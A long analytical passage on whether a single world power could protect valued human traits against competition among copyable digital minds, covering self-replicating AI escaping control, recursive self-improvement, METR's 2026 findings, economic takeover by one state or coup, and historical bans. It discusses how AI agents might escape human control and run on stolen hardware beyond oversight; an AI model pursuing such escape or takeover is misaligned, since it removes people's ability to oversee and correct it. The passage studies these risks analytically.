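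Intelligent systems that escaped human control might also plan their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich think this more likely than a return to blind selection, because a superintelligent system would have no reason to submit to such a clumsy process. But a system could plan its own evolution without controlling its rivals. If several such systems designed their successors and competed for hardware, the designs that gained the most hardware would still spread.

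People could also lose control gradually. A company might keep the legal right to choose which models to copy but go bankrupt if it ever refused the most profitable one. Its managers would still approve every release, but competition would determine which models they approved. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model, and not only the model itself, has acquired the ability to evolve. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible damage.

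Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI agents but thinks some will probably escape control eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Even a stalemate would be a problem for Bostrom's policies, because agents that copied themselves on stolen or secretly rented hardware would pay no tax and need no permit. They would have the same advantage as the untaxed outsider in the earlier example, even though they ran inside the singleton's borders.

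## Could valued traits survive without a single power?

Bostrom argues for a singleton on the grounds that domestic policy cannot control outside rivals. Assadi thinks world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, hold back competitive pressure. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants, and separate states could do the same by agreement. If defence had a large enough advantage over attack, nobody would need to forbid them.

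A world government can use force itself, unlike a body for multilateral coordination. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refuse to help a country with civilian nuclear power if it thinks the country is building weapons, but it has no army to stop the country. Assadi would call such a body a world government once it could enforce its own decisions.

### The chance that none of the conditions holds

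Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future if all three conditions were missing. If nobody could, the probability of such a future is at least the probability that all three are missing. He calculates this lower bound by multiplying three chances: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no government, and that defence has no strong advantage given that both are absent. He gives no figures, but if these chances were, for illustration, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound would be 0.18. A 20 per cent chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI would lower it to 0.144.

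The true probability could be higher, because a world government might form and then do nothing about competition, or collapse. Assadi notes that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time before Earth stops supporting life. The factors also depend on one another. A world too divided to form a government may be too divided to keep treaties, and if the second factor is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the bound rises to 0.27. If all three factors were equal, each would have to be about 0.21 to bring the bound below 1 per cent.

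An evolutionary future could turn out well, so the bound isn't the probability that consciousness or leisure disappears. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea interview about the paper, Assadi explains that what matters is whether anyone chose the outcome beforehand. He expects the minds living in such a future to find it reasonable, because many things work better when the people involved like them. Their approval therefore wouldn't show that humanity had chosen it.

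### Why rational powers fail to agree

People sometimes solve collective problems without a government. Assadi takes an example from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They enforced these rules themselves. A fisher who took someone else's spot would presumably have met its rightful user, whereas nobody would run into the hidden copies in Hanson's example of John Smith.

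In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains in general terms why agreements fail. He argues that there is nearly always a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, the stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do at least as well under any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

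Fearon finds two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a settlement. The first is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If the stronger state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent, it will refuse an offer of 70 per cent of the territory, but its rival can't tell whether it is bluffing. The second is that states can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Both might accept a division of 60 to 40 today, but the weaker state may fear that its rival will use its new territory to demand more next year.

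Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Rival states could draw lots for such a prize, with odds weighted by their strength, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) therefore argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

A treaty to limit the copying of minds would face two obstacles. A state can hide how many copies it runs, and fast copying could change the balance of power before anyone responds. Suppose two equal powers agree to protect leisure, but one secretly breaks the agreement and doubles its output every month while the other's output stays constant. After seven months, it produces 128 times as much as the other and has little reason to fear a penalty.

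### Could technology make agreements hold?

Cryptography might reduce the problem of private information. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without helping an attacker plan one. Assadi suggests that such methods might someday let states reveal only what a negotiation requires. A state might prove that a data centre runs no more than the agreed number of minds, without revealing what they are working on. But the proof wouldn't cover data centres that the state had never declared.

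States could make their promises more credible by paying a deposit that they lose if they are caught cheating. Assadi takes this idea from a proposal for environmental treaties by Jon Hovi and colleagues. If cheating brings a state 100 and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, a deposit above 200 means that cheating loses more than it gains on average, even if the state keeps the 100. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the deposit has to exceed 2,000. No deposit will deter a state that expects to become strong enough to seize the money back.

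Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce their agreements. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design. Assadi describes a 2015 programming competition, the Underhanded C Contest, that shows how hard this could be. Contestants had to write a program for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked innocent but cheated. The winning program could wrongly classify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes.

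Assadi doubts some writers' prediction that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. He argues that the code of systems like today's neural networks may be about as opaque to them as human brains are to humans. Such systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but he thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

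Agreement would also be easier if the parties wanted similar things or had less reason to fight. People usually value extra money less as they get richer, so they will risk less to get it. Suppose a person's utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth in multiples of bare subsistence, and death counts as zero. To double their wealth, a person with ten times subsistence would accept up to a 23 per cent risk of death, while one with a thousand times subsistence would accept only 9 per cent. A mind that valued every unit of wealth equally would accept up to 50 per cent, however rich it was. Assadi warns that this pattern is a contingent fact about human psychology. Selection among copyable minds might well remove it, and Hanson expects most of them to live near subsistence anyway.

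Moral and political aims might converge too. Some apparent disagreements about values may be about facts that better social science could settle. If there are moral truths, careful inquiry might lead everyone to them, and even if there are none, people's values might still converge after enough reflection. But Assadi offers these only as possibilities, and competitors may not give one another time to reflect.

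### What defence would have to achieve

Assadi's example of foragers on remote islands may include the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean. Distance protected such foragers only until farmers had better ships, so a defensive advantage has to survive changes in technology.

The defender's advantage also has to be large enough, and no fixed advantage lasts for ever against a rival that keeps growing faster. Suppose an attacker needs 100 times the defender's resources to win. If a state grows at 4 per cent a year and a neighbour that starts out equal grows at 5 per cent, the state is safe for about 480 years. If the attacker needs a million times as much, that rises to only about 1,440 years.

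But growth has to stop when there is nothing left to claim. A state that holds 1 per cent of all resources then faces at most 99 times its own strength, so it is safe from everyone else combined if attackers need a greater advantage than that to win. A state with only a millionth of the total is safe only if attackers need an advantage of nearly a million to one. A state's share when growth ends therefore matters a great deal, and it may make sense to compete hard until then and enjoy the proceeds only afterwards.

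### Growing first and enjoying later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence the group can later use for whatever it values. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy.

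The humans would not have to do the work themselves. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from what those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Similarly, AI systems that never rest might gather resources for people who want to spend them on music and friendship. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and isn't sure that values and labour separate so neatly.

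Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, applies similar reasoning to a race for space. He imagines two civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with happy people, and the "Locusts" want only to spread as fast as possible. He argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast if they delay spending resources on happy lives until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

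Until then, their self-replicating probes would only have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Each probe already needs a vast store of data for navigation and construction, and these instructions might add a billionth to it. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman estimates that the probes might travel only one part in a trillion slower. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

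The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the probes run out of new territory before this small penalty has much effect. If space contained unlimited resources, even this penalty would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to protect the instructions from mutation.

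A disadvantage that slows a group's growth for the whole race eventually leaves it further behind than a temporary one. Suppose two groups start out equal and grow at 5 per cent a year, but one stops growing for its first ten years. It will then stay at about 61 per cent of the other's size for as long as both keep growing at that rate. If it instead grows at 4 per cent throughout, it does better than this for the first 51 years, but it is down to 38 per cent of its rival's size after 100 years and less than one fourteen-thousandth after 1,000.

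Even a one-time delay can be ruinous if growth is fast. In an economy that doubles every month, a group that pauses for ten months ends up about a thousandth the size of its rival. Christiano argued that if people care less about the distant future than AI systems do, this might give those systems only a one-time advantage. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai replies that even this could cost humanity much of the future's value, and that people may fail to copy a strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano also worries that people might hand their resources to an AI with bad values because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

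A commenter on Shulman's post agrees that the Eudaimonians could succeed, but says they would also need a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone points out in reply that programming self-control into a probe is different from finding a human with that much patience. Uploads would be more like the human, and their values could drift while they waited.

### Agents that want the race

Carlsmith doubts that agents with good values can copy every useful strategy. Suppose a civilization can burn the resources of 100 star systems it owns to reach ten new ones before its rival does. Agents that care only about growing and consuming will do this. A civilization that wants to fill star systems with happy lives will refuse and let its rival take the ten, because burning would leave it with 90 fewer systems. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to burn resources too when this increases the total they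 can eventually use, but in this example it reduces the total.

Good agents may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie, steal, or use methods that cause suffering. They may have to protect fragile humans whom an enemy could threaten. They may spend resources to prevent value drift, while a rival may not care what its descendants want. Carlsmith accepts that liberal societies have done well so far, but he thinks roughly a century of success is weak evidence about how they would fare against all the political systems that might compete with them.

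Some of these handicaps matter much less than others in the long run. The cost of feeding a fixed number of humans becomes trivial as the economy grows, although an enemy could still take them hostage. Checking every copy for value drift reduces growth permanently, but perhaps only slightly. If it lowered annual growth from 5 per cent to 4.995 per cent, the careful group would be only about 5 per cent smaller than its rival after 1,000 years. Refusing to deceive could be a much greater handicap if deception were the easiest way to win a war.

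Carlsmith is optimistic that reliable treaties could end many ordinary arms races, which every party would rather stop. Treaties would not restrain power maximizers, because they value expansion for its own sake.

The territorial dispute shows how such preferences could rule out a settlement. The states could accept a range of divisions because both disliked war. If the weaker state instead enjoyed fighting and valued a war at 20, it would expect 40 + 20 = 60 from fighting, while the stronger state would still expect 50. They would need a total of 110 to keep the peace, but they have only 100 to divide. An agent that wants only to grow might still accept a border if war would slow its growth, so Carlsmith may be too pessimistic about bargaining with it over territory. But it would not agree to conserve the resources on its side, since it has no use for them except growth.

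Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, though he finds the control this might take frightening. He admits that he has picked the worst possible rival, and competition may never produce it. But selection could gradually move ordinary agents in that direction if those that came to value power for its own sake did slightly better than the rest.

The danger also depends on whether defence is easier than attack. One commenter on the talk puts the probability that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and concludes that ignoring power maximizers would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value on average. That figure implies a total loss if attack is easier and a negligible loss if defence is easier. The commenter argues that targets in space are far away and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever settles first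 can defend them with a small fraction of what they own. The commenter conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge.

### What remains of Bostrom's "only"

If defence takes few enough resources, Bostrom is wrong that only a singleton could protect valued traits. But a state that could ignore its neighbours would still have to deal with selection among its own residents, so it would need many of the taxes, limits and inspections that Bostrom wants from a singleton. His argument would then apply to each territory separately, and would show that the local government must have no serious rivals at home, which is a much weaker requirement than a single world authority.

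A successful agreement between states is less damaging to his claim, because his broad definition of a singleton includes stable alliances.

Strategy-stealing is a reason to doubt a different premise, that a power must give up productivity to protect what it values. If the power can postpone enjoying what it values until the race is over, it may lose almost no productivity during the race. But once it starts spending resources on good lives, it may be vulnerable to rivals that spend everything on weapons. Shulman's Eudaimonians therefore need patience, and either a defence that takes few resources or a reliable agreement. They also need a large share of the world's resources at the start, because a group that starts with 1 per cent and copies every successful strategy equally well will end up with about 1 per cent.

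Patience and a defended border would not help if a small group could destroy everyone else. The commenter who gave the 80 per cent estimate thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that advanced agents could cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything in its path. Another reader objected that defence would hardly have the advantage in such a universe. The commenter replied that "defence-dominant" referred only to fights over resources, and that vacuum decay gives nobody any resources.

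Suppose each of 1,000 independent powers has a one-in-10,000 chance per century of using such a weapon. The chance that all of them refrain for ten centuries is only about 37 per cent. To survive much longer, they would need to police every place where someone could build the weapon, with no territory exempt from inspection. They might still avoid a singleton in Bostrom's sense if the police had authority over nothing else.

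## Could a single power form before competition has changed the population?

A singleton will protect valued traits only if the minds that control it still value them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) thinks uploads would probably try to form a singleton to escape endless competition, but warns that competition might give them values humans would find quite alien before they succeeded. Assadi makes the same point about competition in general. A later generation may get the chance to stop competition and choose a future, but if competition has already changed what people want, that generation will choose according to the changed values.

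How long a single power has to form depends on how fast the population grows. Suppose lineages that value leisure start as 90 per cent of all digital minds and grow a fifth more slowly than the rest. If the others grow at 3 per cent a year, the leisured lineages become a minority after about 370 years. If the others double every month, as in Hanson's forecast, this takes about 16 months. At that rate, if a convention spent two years drafting a world constitution, the leisured lineages' share of the votes would fall from 90 per cent to about a quarter.

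A singleton that formed late could in principle repair some of the damage. Assadi notes that people might reset AI systems to an earlier state if their goals had drifted, and a government could likewise revive stored copies of the first uploads. But the government might not want to, because a population selected for constant work would have little reason to give up hardware to minds that would use it for music rather than work.

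### One project or a whole economy?

A singleton would form fastest if one project built AI systems that improve AI systems and gained a lead large enough for world domination, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. If the project gained that lead within months, competition might have had little time to change the population of digital minds.

Hanson argued about this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools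 often improve one another, but by his count no more than three bursts of such improvement in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought it would be hard to find a better candidate for UberTool, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson explained that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

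Hanson also listed conditions that make one competitor's lead larger or smaller. Leads shrink when rivals can see enough of each other's work to copy it, and when firms buy inputs from one another, because a winner's gains then also go to its suppliers. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more widely. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking far more easily by then.

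Yudkowsky agreed that all these conditions mattered but gave more weight to two others. One was cumulative advantage, where winning once makes it easier to win again. The other, which he called recursivity, was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought these explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's software helped his engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be a better engineer in the next round. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of humans with tools. Yudkowsky later argued that intelligence doesn't become steeply harder to improve, since a modest change from the brains of our ape ancestors had enormous effects.

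Human brains are a weaker precedent than Yudkowsky needs, because chimpanzees couldn't copy them. Hanson's argument relies on improvements spreading to rivals. Software is very easy to copy, though a company can keep it on its own machines. Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement therefore depends largely on whether improvements spread from a project to its rivals faster than they accumulate within it.

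### The race among developers in 2026

On the public record, no developer has kept a lead for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. Some of these changes were between models from the same company. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4.

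The leads have also been small. In Epoch's mid-2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, each with an uncertainty range from about 158 to 169 or 170. The race was just as close in November 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the separate index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026) in second place.

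Models that anyone can download aren't far behind either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

All this supports Hanson. The best evidence for Yudkowsky comes from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though human researchers still controlled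 the work.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so outsiders can't check it. In an informal poll, which is poor evidence, employees with access to the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate, one would expect progress to be much more than 1.9 times as fast, unless something other than labour, such as computing power for experiments, was holding it back.

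The estimate relies partly on three models that Anthropic trained between July and October but had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. Public rankings may therefore miss a lead while it is forming. Zvi also mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

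A company that uses its best tools to build better tools, and keeps them private for a while, looks something like UberTool. But Anthropic sells most of what it builds, and it isn't the only company using its tools this way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Two companies that speed up together will both pull ahead of everyone else, even if neither gains on the other.

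### Why a close race could still have one winner

The same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in capacity, depending on how fast the leader is growing. If the leader's capacity doubles every *d* months and a follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader has 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's capacity. With a four-month lag, the leader has 1.26 times the follower's capacity if capacity doubles every year, 16 times if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 times if it doubles every week.

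The short lags between developers from 2023 to 2026 don't show that rivals would stay close together if progress sharply accelerated. If METR's estimate is right and progress has about doubled in speed, a developer four months behind Anthropic now is missing as much progress as one eight months behind was at the old pace.

The lag could change too. Methods now spread when researchers change jobs, publish or study a rival's product. A company whose AI systems did nearly all the research could employ fewer people who knew its secrets, and it might release less. But a thief who stole one file would get all the AI systems that did the research. Nobody has observed a race of this kind, so past leads are weak evidence about how it would go.

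A group with a lead in software would also have to turn it into power over the physical world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates what this would take for a single company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that bought $1 trillion of it and doubled it nine times would have $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world. Doing this in nine months would require its factories and robots to double every month. Forethought estimates that they would double about once a year just after AI can do all human work. At that rate the company would need nine years, which would give rivals and governments ample time to react. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible if a burst of software improvement came first, but it still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed.

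### One state outgrows the rest

A state is a better candidate, because it starts with more resources and has no government above it. Assadi thinks even a moderate acceleration might be enough if one country got it first. He puts Britain's share of world output at about 1 per cent before the industrial revolution and about 15 per cent after it. A similar jump today might take a country from about 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But several countries could accelerate together, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

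Forethought describes how a modest lead could grow by itself. In exponential growth, two economies with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. But if AI systems and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant.

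If two economies start at 60 and 40, the smaller has reached only 60 by the time the larger has doubled to 120, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 67 per cent. Its share is 86 per cent once it has grown tenfold and 98 per cent once it has grown a hundredfold. The leader gains this share without attacking anyone or breaking a treaty. The growth formula behind these figures can't hold for long, since it soon gives infinite output, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

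Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the US could reach that share. It estimates that Britain's share rose by a factor of eight, and that a similar gain would take the US to about 70 per cent. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

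Cutting off trade would do serious economic damage, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But even if everyone's output fell to a third of its previous level, an economy that doubled every week would recover in about 11 days. A government might readily accept that loss in exchange for permanent dominance.

Copying is a harder problem for the leader. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the US, so American companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad, and the robots would then be abroad too. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought considers such a block most likely if a US-led bloc extended its export controls on AI chips so that it could outgrow authoritarian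 countries, or if a small group seized power in a coup and wanted dominance for its own sake. In the case of a coup, a singleton might form early enough to avoid selection but have no interest in protecting anyone's leisure.

Existing controls leak. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch also found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released five months earlier. By the arithmetic above, a lag of five or seven months would matter little at today's pace but a great deal if capacity doubled every few weeks.

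Economic size doesn't translate directly into control. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul. A country with 95 per cent of world output might be unable to give orders to a nuclear power with 5 per cent. But a state that was the first to learn to block nuclear missiles might conquer the world without any economic lead.

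### Merging, and blocs of copies

If nobody gets a decisive lead at first, a singleton could still form later, as Bostrom discusses in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. A second technological jump, perhaps from uploads to AI systems designed from scratch, might give one power the lead that nobody got from the first. Rivals might unite by treaty. Organizations staffed by copies with the same goals might also grow much larger than human ones, which lose a lot of effort to employees who pursue their own interests.

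Assadi thinks national elites might gradually cede power to global bodies. Very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning, and Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a global one. A new ideology could also unite the world unexpectedly. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would soon rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium and not foreseen the rise of Islam. But these processes take decades or centuries, and a population that doubled every month would change much sooner. A slowdown would give these processes more time. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

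Digital minds might unite faster than human states. Shulman calls a group of related uploads a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group would cooperate far more closely than Hanson's clans, which might form wage cartels. An employer could start every task from a saved, rested copy of such an upload and delete the copy afterwards, which Shulman thinks might multiply productivity severalfold on short tasks. A superorganism could also run the kind of learning experiment that Karnofsky imagines and delete the copies that fail. Uploads that cared about their own survival would resist deletion, so superorganisms would outbid them for hardware.

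Some people might accept such a life without much persuasion. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might see deletion as a soldier sees dying for her country, especially if another copy would carry on their projects.

Deletion also keeps the group united. Copies normally grow apart as they have different experiences, but a superorganism can test one saved mind exhaustively, run a billion copies and replace each before its values change. It could staff an army or a police force with them. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty through joint teams of inspectors, then restore the inspectors to saved states so that they couldn't reveal any secrets they had learned. Shulman suggests that many blocs could combine in this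 way into a singleton.

Superorganisms might also establish a single power by force. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its population to retaliation. A 90 per cent chance of death would deter ordinary individuals. It might not deter members of a superorganism, since they accept deletion every day and new hardware would soon replace the losses.

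A superorganism wouldn't gain power before selection had changed the population, because it would win by competing. Its members would already live much like the ceaseless workers in Bostrom's second scenario, restarted again and again from the same saved, rested state. However, a superorganism that kept returning to the same saved mind could preserve its founder's other values better than a family or a state could. If the founder cared about music and friendship, the group might still want somebody to have them once it had won.

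That would last only until competition between superorganisms forced them to change the saved mind itself. Shulman expects strong pressure to experiment when a small gain in productivity lets a group expand enormously and a small loss pushes it below subsistence. Groups could be ruined if they refused an alteration that made workers faster but might change their values. He therefore recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the first uploads very carefully, so that any singleton their copies form is closer to human values. Such care would be easier if only a few projects made the first digital minds, and much harder if anyone could download one within four months.

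## What happened to past attempts to stop technology or competition?

A power that formed early enough would still have to keep its rules working for a very long time. Nobody has yet tried to restrain digital minds, but governments, guilds and churches have often stopped people from using new tools, trading with foreigners or outworking their neighbours. Some of these restrictions lasted for centuries, and how they ended can help us judge whether a singleton's would last longer.

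### Farming, which nobody chose

Nobody could have restrained the competition that spread farming. As Assadi points out, Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so humanity never got to choose between farming and foraging. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race" because of its effects on early farmers' health. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody decided to make it.

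Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers. Even in poor health, the farmers would outnumber the foragers ten to one in a fight over the land. A band that foresaw this couldn't have saved itself by refusing to farm, because its neighbours would have multiplied anyway. The farmers couldn't easily have gone back to foraging either, because 450 of them would have been left without food.

The change may also have been too slow for anyone to notice. If farmers multiplied 0.3 percentage points a year faster than foragers, they would go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 3,000 years. Over 50 years, their numbers would rise by only about 16 per cent relative to the foragers'.

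The spread of farming is poor evidence about whether control can work, because nobody tried it.

### Japan's guns and closed ports

The best-known story of a country giving up a technology is about guns in Japan, and it is mostly wrong. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth, told it in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. The Japanese adopted European firearms in the sixteenth century and improved them, for example by inventing a cover that let a matchlock fire in the rain. After 1637, they supposedly abandoned guns for more than 200 years, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

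Japanese historians have since rejected the story, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their evidence. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but his officials mainly cared about who could carry swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept using guns against boar and deer. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200.

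Japan restrained the shooting of people. Domains kept registers of guns, and villages decided who could use them. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. A 1610 ordinance made annihilation the penalty for any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords rarely fired on protesting villagers, partly because they feared losing their legitimacy. Enomoto reports that these controls worked fairly well until the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became outlaws with illegal guns.

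This is a better precedent for Bostrom's policies than Perrin's version, because the government left a useful tool in place and suppressed one use of it. Before Toyotomi unified the country, its territories had been at war for over a century, and villagers had to defend themselves against raiders. Once a central government settled disputes between domains, people had less need to carry weapons. Within Japan, the government acted somewhat like what Bostrom calls a singleton, ending an arms race by removing the reasons for it.

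The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, also restricted foreign contact, to exclude Christianity and keep control of foreign trade. In the 1630s they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad on pain of death and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 the Dutch, the only Europeans still allowed to trade, had to live on a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants also traded there in Nagasaki, and some domains dealt with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, so the country was never completely closed. The system lasted until Commodore Perry arrived in 1853 and Japan signed a treaty with the United States the following year.

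### China's empty coast

The founder of China's Ming dynasty intended his ban on private sea trade to be permanent. According to Lim (*From Haijin to Kaihai*, 2013), he wanted to secure the coast and give the state a monopoly of foreign goods such as spices and silver. Foreigners could trade only if they came on official missions bearing tribute to the emperor. From 1372, officials forced people who lived on boats to register as military households and moved them into coastal garrisons. In 1380 a duke told islanders that they could register as civilians if they left before noon, but would become hereditary soldiers if they left after that. The ban remained law until 1567, when the court relaxed it.

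The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in the seventeenth century, went much further. Its enemy was the sea lord Koxinga, whose family dominated trade on the south-east coast and took Taiwan from the Dutch. *Sealords Live in Vain* (Ho, 2011) describes how the Qing tried to starve him out from 1661 by clearing the coast. Troops burned towns along about a thousand miles of it. Hundreds of thousands of people died, and hundreds of thousands more had to leave their homes. Koxinga died in 1662, but the campaign continued against his heirs until the Qing conquered Taiwan in 1683. The court then reopened the coast because its enemy was gone.

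### Guilds and the limit on hard work

Of these cases, European craft guilds come closest to a policy that protects leisured minds from tireless ones. A guild limited who could practise a trade, and often how hard they could compete. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the clockmakers' guild allowed at most 72 masters. Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* explains that many guilds also forbade masters to run a second workshop, exceed an output quota or work outside fixed hours.

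Guilds also resisted tools that would let one worker replace several. In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who feared that a shoemaker who made 70 shoes a day would ruin a hundred or more others who each made 20. A town that needs 2,000 shoes a day can employ 100 shoemakers with the old tools but only 29 with the new ones.

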